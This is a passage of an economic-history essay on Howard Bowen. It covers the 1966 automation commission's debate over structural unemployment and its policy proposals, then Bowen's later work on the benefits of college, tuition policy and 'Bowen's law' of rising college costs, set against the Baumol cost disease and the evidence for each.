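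Killingsworth's theory implies that a boom will benefit educated workers first, while the commission's implies that the largest gains will go to people at the back of the hiring line. The commission could point to 1965, the year after a tax cut, as evidence. Unemployment fell from 7.6 to 5.9 percent among workers with eight years of schooling or less, from 4.8 to 4.1 percent among those who had stopped at high school, and from 1.5 to 1.4 percent among college graduates.

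Unemployment fell from 5.1 percent when the act creating the commission became law to 4.0 percent when the members finished their report, which is good evidence against the strong structural view that it was stuck above 5 percent. But the fall does not show how much the tax cut achieved alone. Military spending on Vietnam also raised demand, and the draft took young men out of the civilian labor force. New government programs gave work and training to people whom employers tended to hire last, and Killingsworth later objected that officials had begun counting some of those enrolled as employed.

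Later events were less favorable to the commission. It had urged the government to bring unemployment down to 3.5 percent or less by the beginning of 1967, but the rate was still close to 4 percent then and did not reach 3.5 percent until 1968. Meanwhile, inflation rose from less than 2 percent in 1965 to more than 5 percent in 1969. There was a limit to how far unemployment could fall, although Killingsworth had been wrong about where it lay.

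The commission accepted that skills and discrimination mattered. It calculated that if nonwhite workers kept the same share of each occupation, their unemployment rate in 1975 would be more than five times the national rate. Even if they continued to move into better jobs at the recent pace, their rate would be about two and a half times the national rate. The commission thought general prosperity was necessary for Black Americans but probably not enough.

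### What the commission recommended

The members unanimously put demand first. Their other proposals were mainly for people a strong economy would still leave out.

The commission wanted the government to act as employer of last resort. Congress would begin with about $2 billion for 500,000 full-time jobs, or $4,000 a job, and expand the program over five years. The commission estimated that hospitals, schools, parks and other public services could use 5.3 million people with fairly low skills. It argued that such jobs cost society almost nothing, because unemployed people consume without producing. This understates the cost, since the program would also need supervisors and equipment. Cities might also have used federal money to pay people they would have hired anyway, so the commission proposed barring projects that reduced existing employment.

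The commission recommended an income floor for families who could not earn enough. Welfare at the time usually took away a dollar of benefits for every dollar a family earned, so a mother who found part-time work could end up no better off. The commission asked Congress to study a negative income tax, under which the Treasury would pay families whose incomes were too low to tax. For example, a family with no earnings might receive $3,000 a year and lose 50 cents of it for each dollar it earned. If it earned $2,000, it would keep $2,000 of the payment and have $4,000 in total.

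However, a family earning $4,000 would still receive $1,000, even though it was already above the floor. The commission wanted an adequate minimum and a reward for work, and hoped to avoid paying families who were not poor. No schedule can fully achieve all three goals, and the choice of schedule affects the cost. The proposals the commission considered ranged from $2 billion to more than $20 billion a year.

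The commission recommended 14 years of free public schooling, which would take everyone through two years of community college or technical school. It also wanted special help for disadvantaged children from age three and retraining throughout working life. It proposed a national computer system to match workers with vacancies and a federal takeover of the employment offices that the states ran with federal money. Sporn and Haggerty opposed the takeover. Sporn thought the states should keep running the offices because the better state services gave the others something to match.

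The government was already experimenting with grants and loans to help unemployed workers move to places with jobs, and the commission wanted a permanent program. Distance could be a problem even within a city. Before the 1965 riots in Watts, a mostly Black district of Los Angeles, one commission member (presumably Aaron, the only one who taught in the city) had his students travel by bus from Watts to the city's main employment areas. Most trips took at least an hour and a half, and the students could not reach one important area in time for work.

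### Bowen's introduction and the call for planning

Bowen wrote the introduction at the commission's request, but according to a note it is not part of the official report, so it is the best guide to his own views. He called technology, on balance, "a great blessing to mankind" and wrote that there should be no thought of deliberately slowing it down. The commission agreed in its own chapters, calling it self-defeating to hold back productivity.

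Bowen paid more attention to the purpose of technology than the official chapters on employment did. He wanted it to serve human purposes, including a cleaner environment and more meaningful work, more than to increase the supply of ordinary consumer goods. He pointed out that about half of the nearly 35 million Americans in poverty lived in households whose breadwinner worked full time, so more jobs alone would not help them. As in his book on business, he judged the economy by society's goals. But he now expected government to lead where private initiative could not reach those goals, with universities and nonprofit institutions also playing important roles.

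He did not say how the country would decide which purposes technology should serve. The official report suggested a national body of private citizens who would discuss goals, follow social trends and set out the alternatives. Beirne, Hayes and Reuther, joined by Bell and Young, thought this too weak and called for democratic national economic planning. They meant the voluntary kind practiced in several Western European countries, in which government, business and unions agree on a forecast and each makes its own decisions in light of it.

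Such planning can help when firms are waiting for each other to invest. A steel company may not build a mill until it expects carmakers to expand, and the carmakers may not expand until they are sure of getting steel. A shared plan gives each side a reason to go ahead. But if the forecast is wrong, many firms will make the same mistake. Sporn objected on political grounds even to the discussion body. He wrote that one official agency for studying national goals would amount to "the denial of the essence of a free society", because many separate groups already debated these questions. The planners wanted all the major interest groups to take part, which partly answers him, though someone would still have to choose the representatives.

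### The comparison with horses

On December 15, 1966, The New York Review of Books published a long critique of the report, probably by the Harvard economist Wassily Leontief. This attribution is an inference. The reviewer compared workers to horses, as Leontief did in the 1980s, and took a special interest in better federal statistics, which also fits him.

The reviewer complained that the commission said more about remedies than about the problem. The commission relied on government spending and tax cuts to maintain employment but did not explain how to stop wages and prices from rising and using up the benefit. Inflation in the following years supported this criticism.

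The deeper objection was that machines might reduce the need for labor however much people spent. The number of horses in the United States had risen for as long as it had been counted, and was about 20 million in 1910. The reviewer imagined a commission on horses in 1907 that projected this growth forward and calculated how much demand would keep every horse employed. Cars, trucks and tractors then took over the work. The economy kept growing and output per remaining farm horse rose sharply, but no amount of deficit spending could have kept the horses employed.

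The commission's equation shows how fast demand must grow to keep people employed at a given rate of productivity growth. If machines could do most jobs better and more cheaply, productivity might grow 20 percent a year, and demand would have to grow even faster. The equation would still hold, but raising demand that fast would no longer be a practical policy.

Farming had already come close to this. After the war, farm output per hour grew 5.7 percent a year while total output grew only 1.4 percent, and the number of farmers and farmworkers fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964. Unlike the horses, many of them found other work, though the commission acknowledged that too many had exchanged rural poverty for an urban ghetto. People can learn new occupations, and demand can move them between industries as long as there are enough tasks they do better or more cheaply than machines.

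The commission had the better evidence for the decade it was asked to study, because productivity was growing at 3 percent a year and showed no sign of reaching 20 percent. But the fall in unemployment by 1966 does not refute the reviewer's horse argument, which is about what would happen if machines became much more capable than they were then. The reviewer was less worried about idleness than about who would receive the income, and joked that horses would have prospered if they had owned stocks and bonds. People can vote, and the reviewer expected them to use politics to get a share of what the machines produced. By this reasoning, the income floor was one of the commission's best ideas, because it could offset any loss in labor's share of income.

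### What became of the recommendations

Congress adopted parts of the program, mostly in the 1970s. It is hard to say how much the commission contributed, because unions, economists and officials had been promoting many of the same ideas.

Congress funded public service jobs in 1971 and expanded them under a 1973 law. The program provided more than 700,000 jobs at its peak in 1978. But critics accused local governments of using it to pay their regular staff, and Congress ended it in the early 1980s.

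The government began testing a negative income tax in New Jersey in 1968. President Richard Nixon proposed an income floor for families with children in 1969. The House passed it twice, but it failed in the Senate. Congress did create a national minimum income for elderly, blind and disabled people in 1972, and in 1975 it introduced a tax credit for low-paid workers with children.

Federal grants for low-income college students followed in 1972, but 14 years of free schooling did not become national policy. The Labor Department helped cities set up computerized job banks from the late 1960s, while the states kept control of their employment offices. Relocation aid never became a general program. Reuther's union was already seeking a fund to protect workers' pensions when a company's plan failed, and the commission had recommended studying the idea. Congress created such a fund in 1974.

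## Why colleges cost what they do, and what they are worth

The automation commission had wanted the public to pay for two years of college for everyone. Whether that would have been worth the money depends on what college achieves and why it costs so much. Bowen addressed both questions in two books he published as a professor at Claremont, after he left the Iowa presidency.

### What students and society get

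In the 1970s the earnings advantage of American college graduates shrank, and some economists concluded that the country was sending too many people to college. Bowen replied in *Investment in Learning* (1977) that they had left out most of the benefits.

He collected several decades of other people's research rather than running a new study. The material included tests given to students at the start and end of college, opinion surveys, alumni's accounts of their education, and figures comparing graduates with other adults. He looked first at changes in individuals' knowledge and reasoning, emotional and moral development, and competence as citizens, workers, parents and consumers. Graduates voted more often, for example, and took better care of their health. He then considered effects on society, such as the results of university research and progress toward equality.

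Much of this evidence does not isolate the effect of college. People who go to college tend to come from richer families and to have done better at school, so they might have voted more and lived longer anyway. Comparing the same students at 18 and 22 avoids that problem, but people mature between those ages whether or not they go to college. Some studies allowed for ability and family background, but few could rule out both explanations.

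Bowen thought the monetary returns, mainly higher earnings, were probably enough to cover the whole cost of higher education, including the wages students gave up while studying. He put the total benefits at about three times the cost or more. Earnings data support the first estimate, but the second was a judgment because benefits such as tolerance and good citizenship had no market price. He concluded that people should decide the future of higher education "primarily on the basis of nonmonetary considerations".

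Suppose that college costs $100 and raises incomes by $100. To reach Bowen's ratio of three to one, the other benefits must be worth $200. A reader who values them at $20 will get a ratio of only 1.2 to one. But the conclusion that college is worth its cost can hold even if Bowen's ratio is too high. If half of the $300 in apparent benefits would have happened without college, the remaining $150 is still more than the $100 cost.

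The economist Walter McMahon later tried to estimate the value of higher education rather than rely on judgment. His *Higher Learning, Greater Good* (2009) put money values on social benefits such as lower crime and more stable democratic institutions, according to TIAA (2010), the pension company for teachers. On the book site Rorotoko, McMahon valued these benefits at an additional 40 percent of graduates' private gains in earnings. This figure is well below Bowen's multiple, but it leaves out private benefits other than earnings, such as better health.

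### Who should pay

Bowen wanted to keep tuition low and opposed making students borrow the full cost of their education. In *The Finance of Higher Education* (1968) he proposed grants to cover a modest budget for students who could not afford one, loans for expenses beyond that, and federal grants that colleges could spend as they chose. He and Paul Servelle published *Who Benefits from Higher Education—and Who Should Pay?* in 1972.

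Bowen argued that students already paid more than tuition. If a student pays $500 in tuition and gives up a job worth $4,500 a year, while the state spends $2,000 on her teaching, she and her family bear $5,000 of the $7,000 total, or about 71 percent. Since other people also gain from her education, he thought it fair for taxpayers to cover much of the rest.

Lee Hansen and Burton Weisbrod challenged this kind of policy in 1969. They found that families with children at the University of California had higher incomes than California families in general, so low tuition could make poorer taxpayers subsidize richer families. Bowen's grants would have brought in more poor students, which answers part of the objection. But a benefit to society justifies a subsidy only if the subsidy changes what people do. If a surgeon's daughter would go to college at full price, society gets the benefit of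 her education without subsidizing it. The case for grants to poor students is therefore stronger than the case for low tuition for everyone.

### Bowen's law

Bowen thought colleges were worth the money but did not think they needed all of it. In *The Costs of Higher Education* (1980), he set out what he called the revenue theory of cost, now better known as Bowen's law. It has five parts, which Popik, in *Bowen's Rule (Bowen's Law; Bowen's Revenue Theory of Cost)*, reproduces from the book:

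1. Colleges mainly want educational excellence, prestige and influence.
2. There is almost no limit to what a college could spend on these goals.
3. Each college raises all the money it can.
4. Each college spends all it raises.
5. Together, these habits push spending ever higher.

Imagine a college with 2,000 students and a budget of $50 million, or $25,000 per student. A donor gives it an endowment that pays $2 million a year. The college could cut tuition by $1,000 per student, but a rival is building laboratories and moving up the rankings. So the college spends $1 million on ten more professors, $600,000 on running a new science center and $400,000 on recruiting students and raising more money from donors. Its cost is now $26,000 per student, even though prices haven't risen and the old budget was enough to run the college the year before.

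One objection is that the law is true by definition, because a nonprofit college has no owners to pay and so its spending has to match its income over time. But Bowen's claim was about cause. He argued that income comes first and the college then finds uses for it. He pointed out that colleges of similar size and standing spent very different amounts per student, which is hard to explain if teaching has a fixed price.

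The third rule is too strong. Archibald and Feldman noted in *Explaining Increases in Higher Education Costs* (2006) that selective colleges often admit students from waiting lists, so they could charge more and still fill their places. They hold back because they want the best students as well as those who can pay. It would be more accurate to say that colleges raise all they can without hurting their quality or reputation.

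Bowen criticized colleges more harshly than many of his fellow administrators did. He thought high-minded goals gave a college "a sort of hunting license" for money, and that colleges spent some of it on lavish buildings and layers of administrators. Kimball (2018), in *Cost Escalation in U.S. Higher Education*, traces this behavior to Charles Eliot, president of Harvard from 1869 to 1909. Eliot believed the universities with the most unrestricted money would win the competition for eminence. He also advised running a constant deficit, because a deficit gave a university a reason to ask for more money.

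If Bowen was right, the way to control costs is to limit what colleges receive. That is slightly at odds with his case for generous public support, but the two can be reconciled, because college as a whole can be worth three times its cost even if the last million dollars a college spends achieves very little.

### The cost disease and the other Bowen

The main rival explanation is the cost disease, which William Baumol and William G. Bowen introduced in a 1966 study of the performing arts. William Bowen (1933–2016), who was not related to Howard, was an economist and president of Princeton from 1972 to 1988. In a lecture at Stanford, William G. Bowen (2012) recalled that Clark Kerr, who chaired the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, gave the name "Bowen's Law" to William's finding that college costs per student rise faster than costs in general. In this section, Bowen's law means Howard's.

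The usual example is a Beethoven string quartet, which took four players 40 minutes to perform in 1826 and still does. Factory workers now produce far more per hour, and their wages have risen accordingly. Musicians' pay has to rise too, or they will find other work, so a performance becomes more expensive compared with manufactured goods.

Suppose the same college, with 2,000 students and a $50 million budget, has no donor and spends $40 million on pay. Over a few years, productivity in the rest of the economy raises real wages by 5 percent. A manufacturer can pay 5 percent more and keep its prices steady, because each worker makes 5 percent more goods. The college has the same professors teaching the same classes, so the extra $2 million it must find to keep them raises its cost from $25,000 to $26,000 per student.

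The best argument for this theory is that it explains rising prices well beyond colleges. Legal advice and dental care have also become more expensive, and few law firms or dentists have donors or an endowment. The theory also explains why efficiency drives tend to disappoint. A college can double a class from 25 students to 50, but most people would say this made the education worse.

Both versions of the college end up at $26,000, so telling them apart requires looking at the payroll as well as total cost. Under Bowen's law the college has more staff per student, while under the cost disease it has the same staff at higher pay. Bowen's law also implies that spending will rise and fall with income even if wages elsewhere stay the same. The cost disease implies that college costs will move with the prices of other services that employ highly educated people.

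The theories look alike in one important case. If wages rise and the college cannot raise more money, it cannot spend more. Its cost per student stays flat, and it makes classes larger or hires cheaper teachers instead.

### Testing the two explanations

Bowen relied on the historical record from 1929 to 1979. Real spending per student was roughly flat from the early 1930s to 1950, doubled by 1970 as public funding grew rapidly, and then fell slightly. He thought a steady rise in wages could not explain such uneven changes.

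Archibald and Feldman, who favor the cost disease theory, showed that it could explain at least the 1970s, so the history of that decade fits both theories. Growth in manufacturing productivity slowed from about 3 percent a year in 1960–72 to 1.8 percent in 1973–81, which reduced the upward pressure on wages. Professors' real salaries at public four-year institutions fell by almost a quarter between 1970 and 1982. Cheaper two-year colleges were also expanding, which pulled down the average cost.

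They therefore compared colleges with other industries, in a study published in its final version in 2008. They used price records for 69 categories of consumer spending, 39 of them services, and split the years from 1949–50 to 1993–94 into four-year periods. For each category, they measured how far its real price growth in each period differed from the growth in college costs per student, and averaged the differences. Of the 20 categories closest to college costs, 18 were services, including those of dentists, lawyers and physicians. If services were no more similar to colleges than other categories were, about 11 would be expected, and the chance of getting 18 or more would be 0.0003.

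Stockbrokers were an exception. They are highly educated, but computers made them much more productive, and their prices fell after 1980 while college costs climbed.

This is good evidence that colleges share something with other services. It is weaker evidence against Bowen's law, which the study did not test directly. The probability assumes that the categories are independent, but prices in several of them, such as different kinds of housing, tend to rise and fall together. Between 1949–50 and 1995–96, college costs rose 171 percent in real terms, while prices in the 20 closest categories rose by an average of 91 percent. Something specific to colleges may account for much of the gap.

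In *Baumol and Bowen Cost Effects in Research Universities*, Martin, Hill and Waters (2012) used data on 137 public and about 58 private research universities from 1987 to 2011 to estimate how cost per student varied with enrollment, staffing, pay and the previous year's revenue. They attributed the part of the rise in cost caused by outside wage pressure to the cost disease, and the part caused by the universities' own decisions to Bowen's law. They analyzed the years after the 2008 financial crisis separately because money was tighter then.

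| Universities and period | Rise to be explained, per student (2008 dollars) | Cost disease | Bowen's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, 1987–2005 | $12,126 | 23% | 51% |
| Private, 1987–2005 | $37,725 | 20% | 43% |
| Public, 2008–2011 | $1,644 | 32% | 29% |
| Private, 2008–2011 | $6,014 | 26% | 64% |

The percentages do not add up to 100 because the model left part of each rise unexplained. Martin and colleagues concluded that Bowen's law mattered more in both periods, but their figures for public universities after 2008 show the two effects were about equal.

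The result for the earlier period depends heavily on how Martin and colleagues treated pay. Average pay can rise because the market rate goes up or because a university hires more expensive kinds of staff. They attributed a little under half of the rise in pay at public universities to the universities' own choices. If the whole rise in pay was due to market pressure, the cost disease accounts for about 44 percent of the rise in costs from 1987 to 2005 and Bowen's law for about 30 percent, which reverses the ranking. At private universities, the two shares are roughly equal.

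Their use of revenue is also a problem because a university that expects to pay higher salaries next year may raise tuition this year. Revenue then rises before cost, as Bowen's law implies, even though wages caused both increases.

A simpler approach is to ask how much of the increase went to professors. In Education Next's *Does the Baumol Effect Explain Rising College Costs?*, the policy analyst Andrew Gillen calculated that faculty salaries per student rose by $568 between 1999 and 2015, while total spending per student rose by $5,556. On that basis the cost disease explains about a tenth of the increase, and higher pay for professors clearly was not the main reason spending rose. The estimate of a tenth is probably too low, because it omits benefits and all other staff, including librarians, counselors and computer staff, who are also educated workers that colleges have to compete for.

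Older records also fit poorly with the cost disease. Between 1875 and 1930, American industry became much more productive and income per person rose 332 percent. Kimball found that college costs per student rose only 27 percent, not much more than the 17 percent rise in commodity prices. But enrollment grew twelvefold, so colleges may have saved money by spreading their costs over more students. The finding offers little support for Bowen's law either, since Bowen made no claim about the years before 1929. Kimball thinks nobody has validated either theory.

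Other researchers have studied tuition, which is what students pay rather than what colleges spend. Gordon and Hedlund (2022), in *Accounting for Tuition Increases across U.S. Colleges*, modeled the college market from 1987 to 2010. In their model, the cost disease accounts for 13 to 31 percent of the rise in tuition after colleges' own discounts, and more generous federal aid accounts for 46 to 57 percent. Colleges in the model absorb much of the new money, but this does not test Bowen's first rule, because Gordon and Hedlund assumed that colleges try to maximize quality, which is close to that rule.

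*Tuition too high?* (Pavlov and Katsamakas, 2024) simulates two colleges that compete for students and reputation. Tuition and spending per student rose in four of the five scenarios, including a fundraising campaign and an improvement of facilities. Both fell in the fifth, in which the colleges ignored the rankings. The simulation shows that Bowen's mechanism is coherent, but not how strong it is in practice.

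Recent conditions are harder to reconcile with the third rule. Kelchen (2026), in *Exploring Factors Influencing Administrative Spending in Higher Education*, reports that published tuition nearly doubled in real terms between 1995 and 2015 but has since risen only as fast as inflation. An analysis for Brookings found that most students now pay less after inflation than they did five to ten years ago. A defender of Bowen could reply that colleges still raise all they can, but can raise less because there are fewer students to compete for. This is plausible, but it also shows how hard the rule is to refute.

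Kelchen did not test the two theories, but he found that in years when public universities cut their total spending, 66 percent reduced spending on instruction and only 46 percent reduced spending on research. Bowen would probably have expected them to protect research, because it brings prestige. But outside grants pay for much of it, so universities may have had less to gain by cutting it.

The tests so far cannot cleanly separate the theories. A better test would follow colleges whose income changed for reasons unrelated to wages, such as a stock market fall that hit some endowments harder than others. The theories are also compatible. The cost disease raises the price of a given quality of education, and Bowen's law describes how much quality, or prestige, colleges try to buy. The evidence suggests that both have raised costs, but estimates of how much each contributed depend too much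 on assumptions to show which mattered more.

### The shortage of professors

Bowen's last major study was *American Professors: A National Resource Imperiled* (1986), written with Jack Schuster, a colleague at Claremont. Professors, whose pay the cost disease is supposed to push up, had lost a good deal of income to inflation in the 1970s, and Bowen and Schuster feared that able young people were choosing other careers.

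Bowen and Schuster predicted a shortage of well-qualified professors by the mid-1990s, because the many professors hired during the boom of the 1950s and 1960s would soon retire. They estimated that colleges would need to make roughly 500,000 appointments over 25 years. Hutcheson's *Bowen, Howard (1908–1989)* calls the forecast highly controversial but credits the book with capturing a deep unease in the profession. In 1989 William G. Bowen and Julie Ann Sosa published a similar forecast for the arts and sciences, so both Bowens became associated with the predicted shortage.

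The general shortage did not happen. In many fields, especially the humanities, new PhDs in the 1990s found too few permanent jobs. American universities awarded about 32,000 doctorates in 1986 and more than 42,000 in 1996. States cut their higher education budgets in the recession of the early 1990s. From January 1994, colleges could also no longer make professors retire at 70, and some professors stayed on.

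Colleges also came to rely more on contract and part-time teachers. Martin and colleagues found that between 1987 and 2011, the share of faculty with tenure or a chance of earning it fell from 64 to 53 percent at public research universities and from 50 to 43 percent at private ones.

Bowen and Schuster estimated how many professors colleges would need. Bowen might have been more cautious about that estimate given his own law, since he had written in 1980 that need affects spending only through the people who control the money. When money was short, colleges did not have to replace each retiring professor with another on the same terms.
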